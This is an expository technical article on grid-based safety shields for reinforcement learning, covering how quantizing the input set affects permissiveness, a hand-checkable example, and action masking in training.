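# Input quantization in grid-based shields and its effect on continuous reinforcement-learning actions

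## How a grid-based shield decides which actions are safe

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. An agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many episodes, it adjusts its policy (the rule that turns states into actions) to collect more reward. This procedure does not rule out dangerous actions, either while the agent explores or after training ends. Penalising unsafe behaviour in the reward helps but does not guarantee safety. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to keep a ball bouncing by hitting it, with a penalty of 1 per hit and 1,000 for letting the ball go dead. The resulting strategy was close to optimal under these penalties but still unsafe.

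A shield is a verified component that handles safety separately from reward. It restricts or replaces the agent's actions so that a safety property always holds, whatever the agent has learned. Building one requires a model of at least the part of the environment that matters for safety. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) stress in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the guarantee is always relative to this model, so the shield cannot prevent harm from a hazard the model omits.

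Many physical systems have continuous states and inputs. A steering angle or a motor torque can take any value in a range, so nobody can check every combination of state and input one by one. A grid-based shield makes the problem finite by dividing the state space into boxes and keeping only a finite list of inputs, a step called input quantization. For each box, it stores which of the listed inputs are safe. An agent with continuous actions can propose any value in the range, and almost none of those values are on the list.

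### The system and its two grids

The standard model is a system that moves in discrete time steps:

x' = f(x, u, w)

Here x is the current state, u the control input (the agent's action), w a disturbance such as wind, and x' the state one step later. States, inputs and disturbances come from bounded sets X, U and W, respectively. The designer marks a safe set G inside X, and the safety property is that the state never leaves G. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) uses this set-up for a robot that must avoid obstacles.

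The state grid divides X into boxes of side η, called cells. The shield uses only the cell containing the current state, so it treats all states in a cell the same way. The input grid replaces U with a finite subset Û, usually of values spaced μ apart. For example, if U = [−1, 1] and μ = 0.5, Û has five members. An action in U but outside Û is called an off-grid action.

For every cell c and every û in Û, the synthesis software then computes a successor set F(c, û), which contains all the cells that the system could reach in one step from anywhere in c, under input û and any disturbance. The exact reachable set of a nonlinear system usually can't be computed, so the software computes a larger region that certainly contains it and collects every cell that region touches. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, show that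 F(c, û) must include every cell that the true reachable set meets for the guarantee to hold. Extra cells only make the shield more cautious.

### The safety game

The successor sets define a game between two players. From cell c, the shield picks an input û from Û, and an adversary then picks the next cell from F(c, û). The adversary represents everything the shield cannot control or see: the disturbance, the exact position of the state within its cell, and the over-approximation in the computed successor set. The shield wins if play stays in safe cells forever.

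To solve the game, the algorithm deletes cells until no more deletions are necessary. It starts with S₀, the cells that lie wholly inside G. It then applies an operator, the controllable predecessor, which maps a set of cells S to the cells from which the shield can force the next state into S:

CPre(S) = { c : some û in Û has F(c, û) ⊆ S }

The next set is S₁ = S₀ ∩ CPre(S₀), then S₂ = S₀ ∩ CPre(S₁), and so on. Each round removes the cells from which every listed input might lead outside the current set. Because there are finitely many cells and the set can only shrink, the process stops at a set S\*, the winning region. The shield can guarantee safety forever from these cells using inputs in Û. If S\* is empty, the method has found no shield.

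Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the deletions with a drone flying over a map of square cells in a south-west wind. In the part of the model they draw, the drone can fly north or east, and the wind can turn either move into a north-easterly one. One cell beside a building contains no obstacle, but both moves from it can end in the building, so the algorithm deletes it in the first round. Later rounds delete cells from which the wind can force a collision in two steps, then in three. A shield can therefore forbid an action that causes no immediate collision.

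The permitted inputs come straight from the final set:

P(c) = { û in Û : F(c, û) ⊆ S\* }

Every cell in S\* has at least one entry in this table, because the algorithm deletes any cell without one. The shield provides no guarantee for cells outside S\*.

### Why the table is safe on the real system

The game takes place on an abstraction, while the plant (the real system) has infinitely many states. At run time, the shield looks up the cell c that contains the current state x, and the plant receives some input û from P(c), unchanged. Safety follows by induction. The true next state f(x, û, w) lies in one of the cells of F(c, û), because F covers every starting point in c and every disturbance. All of those cells belong to S\*, so the next cell also has a permitted input and the same argument applies again. Since S\* contains only cells inside G, the state never leaves G.

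Reissig and colleagues call the required link between the plant and its abstraction a feedback refinement relation. The definition assumes that Û is a subset of U and sets two conditions. First, any input that the abstraction allows in a cell must be admissible for the plant at every state in that cell. Second, for any such input, the abstraction's successors must include every cell the plant can land in. *CSymPlan* (2026), a planning and control method for robot arms with many joints, relies on the same two conditions.

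Earlier work mostly used a looser condition, the alternating simulation relation. It requires only that each abstract input have some matching plant input, which may differ between states in the same cell. A controller built on this relation can need the exact state, and it may have to contain the whole abstraction, which Reissig and colleagues note can have millions of states and billions of transitions. Feedback refinement requires the plant and the abstraction to use the same input, so looking up the current cell is enough. Reissig and colleagues also prove the converse, that if plain lookup works for every controller of the abstraction, the feedback refinement relation must hold.

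Calbert, Girard and Jungers (2024), in *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control*, point out that a controller that simply reproduces the abstract input is limited to piecewise constant control. (Other relations in their catalogue allow an interface that computes the plant's input from both the abstract input and the observed state.) For a shield, this means the set of permitted inputs is the same throughout a cell, although an agent may choose different inputs from that set at different points.

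The proof covers only actions in Û. The software has computed no successor set for an off-grid action u, so the table contains no evidence that u is safe or that it is dangerous.

### Most permissive, but only relative to the abstraction

Papers on shielding often call the result the most permissive shield. The term has an exact meaning for safety properties because if two strategies each keep the system safe forever, a strategy that allows whatever either of them allows is also safe. One largest safe strategy therefore contains all the others. Corsi and colleagues build their ideal shield from this strategy. The shield replaces the agent's action only if the strategy does not allow it, and the replacement is an action the strategy allows.

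That ideal refers to the real system. The grid computation yields the largest safe strategy for the abstraction, and Corsi and colleagues note that this does not guarantee maximal permissiveness for the real system. The method may cover fewer states than a perfect shield, or find no controller where one exists. Könighofer and colleagues write that shields do not hinder safe actions, which is correct in the finite models their article assumes, but not when the agent acts in a continuous U and the table lists only Û. A shield that passes an action only if it appears in P(c) will override every off-grid action, including the safe ones.

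The word "relative" therefore covers two possible losses. The shield may exclude states from which safety was possible, or it may keep a state but forbid safe actions there. Either grid can cause either loss, but one enters the calculation at the start and the other at the end.

The state grid affects F(c, û). A wide cell contains many starting points, and F has to cover all of them, so the adversary gains moves that the plant could never make from the actual state. The input grid determines Û. A coarser input grid gives the shield fewer inputs to choose from but doesn't change the adversary's moves under each remaining input. Both effects make CPre smaller, so a coarse grid of either kind makes the shield less permissive but never less safe.

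The shield rejects an input in Û when the successor set computed for it touches a deleted cell. That overlap may result only from the coarseness of the state grid, in which case smaller cells may make the input available again. Smaller cells don't help with off-grid actions, because the software computes successor sets only for members of Û, and the table contains only those inputs however small η becomes.

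### UPPAAL Coshy as a current example

Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) present *UPPAAL COSHY*, a tool that automates this procedure inside UPPAAL, a software suite for modelling and verifying timed systems. The user describes the system, states the safety property, and sets the range and number of cells for each state variable. The tool builds a rectangular grid, solves the game, and returns a table of allowed actions for each cell. The tool's formal model requires a finite set of actions from the start.

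The running example is again the bouncing ball. Every 0.1 seconds the player chooses whether to hit the ball, and a hit works only when the ball is at least four metres up. The grid divides velocity into 1,300 intervals and height into 550, and the ball has two modes (in the air or stopped), which gives 1,430,000 cells. Synthesising the shield took 218 seconds. Many neighbouring cells allow the same actions, so a second algorithm merged the cells into 2,972 rectangular regions without changing what the shield permits. A strategy trained only to minimise hits never hit the ball and failed in all 10,000 simulated runs. An agent trained under the shield used about 35 hits per 120 seconds and did not fail in any of 10,000 runs.

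The example also shows how much the choice of abstraction can matter. On a coarser grid, the ball's shield allows fewer actions and can end up allowing none anywhere. But with the same physics and the same two actions, replacing height with mechanical energy as a grid variable made 1,300 cells enough for a shield, which took five seconds to synthesize.

The soundness argument above does not fully apply to Coshy, because Coshy does not compute guaranteed successor sets. It simulates the system from a regular pattern of sample points in each cell and records where the simulations end, so it can miss a cell that the plant could reach. The adversary then has too few moves, and the shield may allow unsafe actions. The authors therefore check the finished shield statistically. For the simulated ball, their test puts the probability of failure within 120 seconds below 0.00053 at 99% confidence,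 which is strong evidence of safety but not a proof.

When the actuator is a switch, Coshy's finite action set Û equals the full action set U, so input quantization removes no actions. In the ball model, for example, the player either hits the ball or does not, and in another of the tool's test models a pump is either on or off.

### Where the shield meets the agent

An agent with a continuous actuator usually has a continuous policy. For each state, the policy gives a probability density over U, and the agent draws its action from that density. Unless the software clips the action to an end of the range, the probability that it exactly equals one of the finitely many values in the table is zero. The shield therefore needs a rule that connects the table to the agent, and this rule can go in one of two places.

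A pre-shield offers the agent only safe actions to choose from. A post-shield sits between the agent and the environment, checks the action the agent has chosen, and corrects it if necessary. An override occurs when a shield executes an action other than the one proposed. Könighofer and colleagues define pre-shields and post-shields by position in this way, whereas Corsi and colleagues use "pre-shielding" for shields active during training and "post-shielding" for shields added at deployment. Brorholt and colleagues made a similar distinction in their 2023 paper. The definition by position is more useful for continuous actions because it distinguishes agents that see the list of safe actions from agents that do not.

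A pre-shield is easy to attach when the agent has a finite set of actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a library in which the pre-shield gives the agent a Boolean mask at every training step, marking each action as allowed or not. A continuous policy cannot use such a mask because its set of actions is not finite.

The methods for changing an agent's behaviour also have established names, which *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sets out for both discrete and continuous actions. Action replacement replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, such as a random safe action or the output of a backup controller. Action projection substitutes the safe action closest to the one proposed. Both correct an action after the policy proposes it, so they belong to post-shields. Action masking lets the policy choose only among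 safe actions, as a pre-shield does.

In all of these, "safe" means only "verified as safe". Krasowski and colleagues distinguish verified actions from the larger set of safe actions, because a sound check may reject a safe action but never accepts an unsafe one. In a grid-based shield, the verified actions are the permitted inputs P(c), which are a few points. The safe action set, meaning all continuous actions that keep the next state in the winning region, may be an interval around them. Projection onto P(c) therefore moves a safe off-grid proposal to a permitted input, even though the proposal needed no correction.

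## What is lost when the inputs are reduced to a finite set

Designers usually obtain Û by laying a regular grid over the input range. *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment* (2023) quantizes states and inputs uniformly, with a separate step size for each, and *Abstraction-Based Output-Feedback Control with State-Based Specifications* (2021) keeps one representative input per grid cell. The safety proof covers that input but not its neighbours.

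Each extra input adds successor sets to compute, so the designer has a reason to choose a large input step μ and accept a less permissive shield.

### Why a shorter list never helps

Take two shields with the same cells and the same successor sets, and suppose that the list of one, Û₁, is a subset of the list of the other, Û₂. Any input in Û₁ that is certain to lead from a cell into S is also in Û₂, so for every set S:

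CPre₁(S) ⊆ CPre₂(S)

CPre is also monotone. If S ⊆ T, then CPre(S) ⊆ CPre(T), because any input certain to lead into S is certain to lead into T.

Now run the safety game for both shields. Let Aₖ be the cells that remain after k rounds with the shorter list, and Bₖ the cells that remain with the longer one. Both start from the same safe cells, so A₀ = B₀ = S₀. If Aₖ ⊆ Bₖ after some round, then

Aₖ₊₁ = S₀ ∩ CPre₁(Aₖ) ⊆ S₀ ∩ CPre₂(Aₖ) ⊆ S₀ ∩ CPre₂(Bₖ) = Bₖ₊₁

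By induction, the inclusion holds in every round, so the final winning regions satisfy A\* ⊆ B\*. Any û in Û₁ with F(c, û) ⊆ A\* is therefore also in Û₂ and has F(c, û) ⊆ B\*, so P₁(c) ⊆ P₂(c) for the permitted inputs in every cell.

Removing one input from the set can therefore restrict the use of those that remain. If a cell has no other safe input, the algorithm deletes the cell and forbids any remaining input wherever it might lead there.

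Kim, Arcak and Seshia (2019), in *Flexible Computational Pipelines for Robust Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis*, prove a more general version. They build the controlled predecessor from a few small operators and show that each is monotone, meaning that a coarser model never gives a less cautious result. A chain of monotone operators is itself monotone, so the whole computation is too. Reissig and colleagues likewise recommend in a footnote that the abstraction include an input whenever its successor set can be computed for a cell, because more available inputs make the game easier to solve.

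The proof requires the longer list to contain the shorter one, and a smaller step does not ensure this. On the range [−2, 2], multiples of μ = 1 give the list {−2, −1, 0, 1, 2}. Halving the step to 0.5 keeps these five values and adds four more, so it cannot make the shield worse. A step of 0.7 gives {−1.4, −0.7, 0, 0.7, 1.4}, which shares only zero with the original list. If staying safe in some cell required −1 or −2, the new list may not contain a substitute. Halving is safe for the same reason that the quantizers Kim and colleagues describe are nested. Those quantizers locate a value with a string of bits, and each extra bit halves the current interval, so a quantizer with fewer bits is always a coarser version of one with more.

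### An example small enough to check by hand

The following system is an invented illustration and comes from no published paper:

x' = 1.5x + u + w

The safe set is [−1, 1], the input u can take any value in [−2, 2], and the disturbance satisfies |w| ≤ 0.15. The system is unstable because each step multiplies the state by 1.5. From x = 0.5, with no input or disturbance, the state reaches 0.75 and then 1.125, which is outside the safe set.

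Ten cells of width η = 0.2 cover the safe set, with centres at ±0.1, ±0.3, ±0.5, ±0.7 and ±0.9. Every state in a cell lies within 0.1 of the centre c. One step stretches that distance to 0.15, and the disturbance adds up to another 0.15. The successors of the cell under input û therefore fill the interval

[1.5c + û − 0.3, 1.5c + û + 0.3]

This interval fits inside the safe set exactly when 1.5c + û lies between −0.7 and 0.7. So from any cell, the inputs that keep every possible successor in [−1, 1] range continuously from −1.5c − 0.7 to −1.5c + 0.7, within the actuator limits of ±2.

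### One budget for cells, inputs and disturbance

How coarse can the input grid be before the shield starts losing cells? From the cell with centre c, the ideal input is −1.5c, which sends the centre to zero. That value is usually missing from the list, so the shield has to make do with the nearest listed value. If the grid reaches far enough in both directions, the nearest value is off by at most μ/2. The successors then lie no further from zero than

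μ/2 + 1.5η/2 + 0.15

and the cell is safe if this sum is at most 1. Doubling both sides gives a sufficient condition:

1.5η + μ + 2(0.15) ≤ 2

The left-hand side adds the stretched width of a cell, the input step and the full spread of the disturbance, and this sum must fit within the width of the safe set on the right. With η = 0.2, the condition becomes μ ≤ 1.4. Smaller cells raise this limit on the input step, but never above 1.7, and a stronger wind lowers it.

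*Stabilization of discrete-time piecewise affine systems with quantized signals* (2015) uses a similar condition for a controller that computes an exact input and then rounds it. It treats the rounding error as a bounded disturbance. The region remains invariant (the state never leaves it) if the set reachable in one step, enlarged by every possible effect of the rounding, fits inside the region.

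A theorem in Liu's *Robust Abstractions for Control Synthesis* (2018) extends the idea to nonlinear systems, provided that the ranges of states and inputs are closed and bounded and that small changes in state or input have proportionately bounded effects. For any disturbance bound δ₁ and larger bound δ₂, η and μ can always be chosen so that the finite abstraction is sound against δ₁ but no more conservative than the real system under δ₂. If some controller can keep the system safe under disturbances up to δ₂, solving the finite game will therefore yield one that keeps it safe under disturbances up to δ₁. The proof matches each continuous input with a multiple of μ just below it, and the gap between δ₁ and δ₂ must cover both the resulting error and the error from the cells.

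A fine enough grid recovers any state from which safety was possible with some margin. Liu leaves open how much computation this takes. The theorem also guarantees only that each continuous input has a nearby input in the finite set, not that the set includes the continuous input itself.

### Three inputs lose every cell, five lose none

Suppose the designer picks Û = {−2, 0, 2}. The step is 2, above the guaranteed limit of 1.4, so the condition is inconclusive and the game has to be solved. By symmetry, it is enough to follow the cells to the right of zero.

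From the cell centred at 0.5, the input u = 0 gives successors in [0.45, 1.05], which extends past the upper edge of the safe set, and u = −2 gives [−1.55, −0.95], which extends past the lower edge. Both inputs also fail from the cell centred at 0.7, where the successors lie in [0.75, 1.35] or [−1.25, −0.65]. The algorithm therefore deletes both cells and their mirror images in the first round. The other cells survive that round because u = 0 keeps all successors in the safe set from the cells at 0.1 and 0.3, and u = −2 does so from the cell at 0.9.

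In the second round, the algorithm keeps a cell only if some input avoids the deleted cells, and no remaining cell has such an input. From the cell at 0.1, u = 0 leads to [−0.15, 0.45], which overlaps the deleted cell [0.4, 0.6]. From 0.3, it leads to [0.15, 0.75], which overlaps both deleted cells. From 0.9, the input −2 leads to [−0.95, −0.35], which overlaps the mirror images of those cells. The algorithm therefore deletes all the remaining cells, and the winning region is empty.

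With −1 and 1 also available, each of the ten cells has an input that keeps every successor in the safe set, so the algorithm deletes no cells and all ten are winning.

| Cell | Continuous inputs safe from the whole cell | Left by {−2, 0, 2} after round one | Permitted with {−2, −1, 0, 1, 2} |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.2] | −0.85 to 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| [0.2, 0.4] | −1.15 to 0.25 | 0 | −1, 0 |
| [0.4, 0.6] | −1.45 to −0.05 | none | −1 |
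| [0.6, 0.8] | −1.75 to −0.35 | none | −1 |
| [0.8, 1.0] | −2.00 to −0.65 | −2 | −2, −1 |

The second column assumes that all ten cells are in the winning region. At the cells where the three-input shield first failed, the safe inputs covered a range 1.4 wide, which lay entirely in the gap between −2 and 0.

The position of the inputs matters more here than their number. The three inputs {−1.4, 0, 1.4} meet the budget condition and keep all ten cells. The two inputs {−0.8, 0.8} also keep all ten, because −0.8 lies in every range in the second column and 0.8 does the same for the mirror images. Their spacing of 1.6 violates the budget condition, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Using {−1.5, 0, 1.5} instead reduces the step to 1.5 and adds an input, but it loses all ten cells and leaves no shield. None of these three inputs falls between −1.45 and −0.05, so the cell centred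 at 0.5 is removed first, and the rest are removed in the next round.

### States lost and actions lost

Quantizing to five inputs reduces the set of actions the shield permits, even though the winning region is still as large as possible. Measuring only the states the shield covers would therefore miss this loss.

If the shield used the exact state x = 0.1 and could approve any real number, it would allow every u from −1.0 to 0.7, since 0.15 + u ± 0.15 then stays within [−1, 1]. But it uses only the grid cell [0, 0.2] that contains the state, which narrows the safe range to −0.85 to 0.55. The state grid therefore reduces the width of the range from 1.7 to 1.4, and the input grid reduces what remains to the single value 0.

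At x = 0.1, the input u = −0.3 is safe because the next state would lie between −0.3 and 0, near the middle of the safe set. A shield that passes only listed inputs still overrides an agent that proposes it. Halving the step to 0.5 adds −0.5 and 0.5 to the permitted inputs, and halving it again brings the total to six, but the shield still blocks the safe values between them. Smaller grid cells help little, because at most two of the five original inputs, −1 and 0, could be permitted at x = 0.1 however small the cells are.

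Reducing the inputs to a finite set can hurt task performance even when the system stays safe. Suppose the agent's task is to hold the state at 0.1 with no disturbance. The input −0.05 would do this safely, but it is not in the finite set. If the agent always takes the permitted input of smallest magnitude, the state moves from 0.1 to 0.15, 0.225, 0.338 and 0.506. At 0.506 the only permitted input is −1, and the state jumps to −0.241. The system stays safe throughout but never settles.

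The two-input shield {−0.8, 0.8} is more extreme. It loses no states, but it permits exactly one input in each cell, so the agent has no choice and the shield is in effect the controller.

In work on symbolic control (controller design on finite abstractions), Adimoolam (2014), in *Parametrization of completeness in symbolic abstraction of bounded input linear systems*, calls an abstraction sound if every control law found on it has a counterpart in the real system, and complete if every control law of the real system has a counterpart in the abstraction. He argues that soundness is indispensable, while completeness is a matter of degree. Lost states and lost actions are both failures of completeness, but the term doesn't distinguish between them, and the difference matters at x = 0.1.

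Adimoolam's own construction also loses actions, specifically those closest to the actuator's limits. It adds a feedback correction to compensate for the difference between the true state and its grid point, and the corrected input must stay within those limits. In his example, the input lies between −5 and 5 and a state error of 0.1 can require a correction of 0.4, so he removes the inputs nearest −5 and 5 to leave room for it. A grid-based shield can keep the extreme values and instead lose nearly all the values between its listed inputs.

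For switched systems, whose only input is a choice among finitely many modes, *Low-Complexity Quantized Switching Controllers using Approximate Bisimulation* (2012) bounds how far a controller computed on a state grid is from the most permissive one. All of the loss comes from the state grid because no modes are left out. When a continuous input is reduced to a finite set, the omitted input values can also contribute to the loss.

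As the bound on |w| rises, the five-input shield also loses its actions gradually but its states all at once. *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (2026) computes the largest perturbation of a system that leaves its predecessor operators, and hence the synthesized controller, unchanged. A similar calculation for this shield raises the bound from 0.15. Just above 0.20, the outermost cells lose their strongest input, and just above 0.30, the cells at ±0.3 are down to one input each. The winning region is still whole at 0.40. Above that, the cells at ±0.3 have no input left, no successor interval fits in the remaining gaps, and all ten cells are removed in two rounds.

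### When a few inputs are enough

Two well-placed inputs can keep the scalar system safe because each one covers a large part of the safe set. For a fixed input u, the states that remain safe for one step form an interval at most 1.7/1.5, or about 1.13, wide. The safe set is 2 wide, so one input is not enough, but two can be. If the system stretched distances more in each step, each input would cover less of the safe set, and the finite set would need more inputs.

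*Minimal Information Control Invariance via Vector Quantization* (Yuceel, Tchalakov and Mitra, 2026) studies the minimum number of control signals needed to keep a system inside a given region. Its lower bound comes from the invariance entropy h, the exponential rate at which this number grows as the system runs for longer without a new decision. A controller that decides once every T seconds therefore needs at least e^(hT) different signals.

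In a test on a simulated quadrotor with a 12-dimensional state and four inputs (thrust and three torques), a neural network learned both a partition of the states and one 0.02-second control signal for each region. Nearly all simulated flights stayed inside Q for the full ten seconds when the network used 14 to 36 signals, but under 10% did when it used fewer than 14. A version with 26 signals kept 99.979% of flights inside Q, about the same as a uniform grid of 4,096 cells with a separately trained signal for each.

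The result is good evidence that few inputs can preserve the states, even on a system far larger than the scalar example, and the collapse below 14 resembles the sudden loss in that example. But 14 is the threshold observed with one training method, and Yuceel and colleagues note that the true minimum may be lower. The region Q was a small neighbourhood of hovering, and both the simulations and the certificates used a polynomial approximation of the dynamics. The network's signals were also fitted to its partition, unlike the inputs in a uniform grid. Above all, the quadrotor's controller has one signal per region, like the two-input shield, so the experiment leaves open how many inputs an agent would need to do anything beyond keeping the system safe.

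Extreme inputs alone can be enough if decisions come often. In the scalar example {−2, 2} fails immediately, because from the centre of the safe set either input throws the state all the way to the edge or beyond. Now let the shield decide four times as often on the same physical system. Each shorter step obeys, to three decimals,

x' = 1.107x + 0.213u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.032

A full push now moves the state by only about 0.43. From every cell to the right of zero, an input of −2 keeps all successors between −0.46 and 0.72, and an input of 2 does the same on the left. All ten cells are therefore winning with only these two inputs. Near the centre, where both are permitted, an agent could also approximate a moderate push by alternating between them, but the actuator would then switch constantly.

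Stable systems need even fewer inputs. If the factor in the original example were 0.8 instead of 1.5, u = 0 alone would keep every cell safe.

### When fine corrections matter

The budget condition rules out a coarse list of inputs most clearly when the safe region is narrow. Halving the safe set of the scalar example to [−0.5, 0.5] lowers the guaranteed step from 1.4 to 0.4, because the cells and the disturbance still take up 0.6 and the total width is now only 1. Similarly, a shield for a vehicle in a narrow corridor may need a small steering correction where either no correction or a large one would make the vehicle hit a wall.

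Large disturbances also reduce the margin. If |w| could reach 0.5, the guaranteed step in the original safe set would fall to 0.7. Greater instability mainly increases the number of inputs needed. Raising the growth factor from 1.5 to 2 lowers the guaranteed step only to 1.3, but it raises the largest correction under the ideal rule from 1.35 to 1.8, so the list has to cover a wider range at a slightly closer spacing.

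A grid that seems fine enough for each input separately can contain no safe action when the inputs act together. Suppose two motors push on the same object and the total force has to be between 0.4 and 0.6. Motors with continuous inputs can achieve this in infinitely many ways. If each motor can run only at −1, 0 or 1, every total is a whole number, so none of the nine combinations is safe.

The vehicle model that Kim and colleagues use to demonstrate their software on a target-reaching task shows a milder form of this coupling. Its inputs are two speeds, 0.25 and 0.5, and three steering values, −1.5, 0 and 1.5. The heading changes by (v/1.4) sin ω per step, where v is the speed and ω the steering input, so the vehicle can go straight or turn in either direction by about 0.18 radians at the lower speed and 0.36 at the higher one. With continuous steering, it could make the 0.18-radian turn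 at either speed. With the listed values, it can make that turn only at the lower speed, so coarse steering values also limit the choice of speed.

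## Giving the learning agent the same finite set of actions

The simplest way to stop a shield from overriding safe off-grid actions is to replace the continuous policy with one that chooses only from Û, so that every proposal has an entry in the table. The shield can still forbid a safe input when its cells are too wide, as with −1 at x = 0.1 in the five-input example. The agent also trains under the same limits it will have in use, so it learns what it can achieve with the permitted inputs and spends no time refining off-grid actions that the shield would replace.

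Two shielding papers from June 2026 assume a shared action set. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) define a shield as acting on a system only if the two have the same actions. Their abstraction merges states but does not change the actions. The library in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* requires a user-supplied function that translates observations into abstract states, rounding continuous values where necessary, but it requires no such function for actions.

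Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, some policy that obeys their shield earns nearly as much reward as any safe policy of the system. Their shields keep the probability of a violation below a threshold but do not rule violations out. The construction requires finitely many actions. A designer with a continuous actuator can meet that requirement by restricting the system to Û, but the theorem then compares the shielded agent only with other agents restricted to Û, so it does not cover the reward lost by giving up the rest of U.

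### How masking enters the learning rule

A neural-network policy for a finite list outputs one number z(u), called a logit, for each input u. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(u) = exp z(u) / Σ exp z(v), summing over all v in Û

Masking sets the probability of every forbidden input to zero and renormalises the rest. In cell c, this gives

π′(u) = exp z(u) / Σ exp z(v), summing over v in P(c) only

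for each permitted u. The sum is never empty, because every winning cell has at least one permitted input. Suppose the policy gives −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 the probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, and the state lies in the cell [0.2, 0.4], where the example shield permits −1 and 0. Masking raises the probabilities of those two inputs to 0.4 and 0.6.

Policy-gradient methods then raise the logits of inputs that led to high returns. If the agent sampled u, the gradient of log π′(u) is 1 − π′(u) with respect to the logit of u and −π′(v) with respect to the logit of every other input v. A forbidden input has probability zero, so its logit doesn't change. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) proves that this is a valid policy-gradient update.

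The software has to use the masked probabilities in the update as well as in sampling. If the agent in the example samples 0, the correct gradient is 0.4 for the logit of 0 and −0.4 for the logit of −1. With the unmasked probabilities, the gradient for the logit of 0 would be 0.7, and the update would also adjust the logits of three inputs that the agent could not have chosen. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), which introduces a research platform for real-time strategy games, uses the term naive masking for masking only during sampling. Earlier tests on simple tasks had found no disadvantage, but naive masking did worse in the full game.

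Forbidden logits receive no gradient, so the agent does not learn to avoid forbidden inputs. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out that training lowers the probability of a permitted action with a bad outcome but does not penalise a forbidden action. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training.

Q-learning needs a similar restriction. It estimates Q(x, u), the return the agent can expect after taking input u in state x, and moves each estimate towards a target. If the next state x′ lies in cell c′, the masked target is

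y = r + γ max Q(x′, u′), over u′ in P(c′) only

where r is the reward and γ (here a discount factor below 1) reduces the weight of later rewards. Masking only the choice of action would leave an error in the target. Suppose r = 1, γ = 0.9, and the next cell permits only −1, with an estimated value of 5. The network also gives the forbidden input 0 a value of 8, which no experience has tested. The correct target is 5.5, but an unrestricted maximum gives 8.2, and later updates would spread that error to earlier states.

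### Pre-shielding and post-shielding in five case studies

Brorholt and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on five systems, each with a finite set of actions. The simplest is a random walk in which the agent has to cross a line before time runs out, using a slow move with a small penalty or a fast move with a larger one. The others are the bouncing ball, a car that follows another as closely as possible without crashing, a converter that has to keep its output between 14.5 and 15.5 volts, and an oil pump that has to keep the volume in a tank within limits.

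Their shields come from sampled transitions, as Coshy's do, so the evidence for safety is statistical. In the ball example, with a grid of 900,000 cells, sampling two points per dimension produced a shield that allowed an unsafe run. With four points per dimension, a random agent completed a million shielded episodes without a violation, so the probability of safety is above 99.9999% at 99% confidence. A random agent tests the shield harder than a trained one because the trained agent may have learned to avoid danger on its own.

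For the ball, JuliaReach, a tool that over-approximates reachable sets, took 41 hours to produce a shield that is safe by construction on a grid of 3.6 million cells. Sampling took 19 minutes on the same grid and produced a largely similar shield. However, sparse sampling can give misleading results. On the converter's coarsest grid, two points per dimension gave a shield that passed the statistical test, but with three or four points the algorithm classified the initial state as unsafe because the extra samples revealed transitions that the sparser pattern had missed.

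Brorholt and colleagues then compared agents trained under the shield (pre-shielding, in their usage) with agents trained without it and corrected only at deployment (post-shielding). The pre-shielded agents performed better overall. For the car, the paper also reports several rules for choosing the replacement when a post-shield intervenes:

| Car-following agent | Cost (lower is better) | Interventions |
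|---|---|---|
| Post-shield, random permitted action | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| Post-shield, fewest interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| Post-shield, lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| Post-shield, agent's preferred permitted action | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| Pre-shield | 6,912 | none |

Choosing replacements to minimise cost saved about 5%, whereas training under the shield saved 39%. Brorholt and colleagues' explanation is that the post-shielded agent may have learned a strategy that relies on unsafe actions, and replacing those actions one at a time does not turn it into a good safe strategy. The pre-shielded agent optimised its behaviour with the restrictions already in place.

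This is strong evidence for training under the shield, but weaker evidence for quantizing a continuous actuator. The ball, the converter and the pump already have on-off actions, so quantization removes none of their options. Only the car, which can accelerate, hold its speed or decelerate, resembles a system with a quantized continuous input, and the paper includes no continuous agent for comparison. The two kinds of agent also differ in when the shield was active and whether they could see the permitted actions, so the 39% can't be attributed to either difference alone. Separating these effects requires a benchmark like Krasowski and colleagues' comparison of replacement, projection and masking.

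A follow-up paper, *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024), keeps the finite action set and improves only the state grid. In one example, a system moves in circles around an obstacle. On a coarse square grid the algorithm deletes every cell, but with angle and radius as coordinates it deletes only the cells that touch the obstacle. Like the switch from height to energy for the ball, this change of coordinates recovers lost states but adds no actions to the set.

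### Why a few actions can be enough for reward

Reinforcement-learning research offers separate evidence that agents can do well with very few actions. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde et al. (2021) replaced the continuous policies of four standard learning algorithms with bang-bang control, which chooses only the minimum or maximum of each input. The restricted agents generally matched the continuous ones on simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a common benchmark. The continuous agents had often learned to choose extreme values without being restricted to them.

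Optimal control theory explains why. Suppose the state changes at the rate f(s) + g(s)a, with a between −1 and 1, and the reward is r(s) minus a cost c(a) for the action. By Pontryagin's maximum principle, an optimal action maximises

r(s) − c(a) + p·(f(s) + g(s)a)

at each moment, where the vector p measures how much a small change in the state is worth. Write q for p·g(s). If actions are free, a appears only in the term qa, which is a straight line, so the maximum lies at −1 or 1 unless q is zero. A cost of |a| adds 0 as a third possible optimum. A cost of a² changes the answer, because qa − a² has its maximum at a = q/2, which can be any value in the range. Whether a short list is enough therefore depends on the reward.

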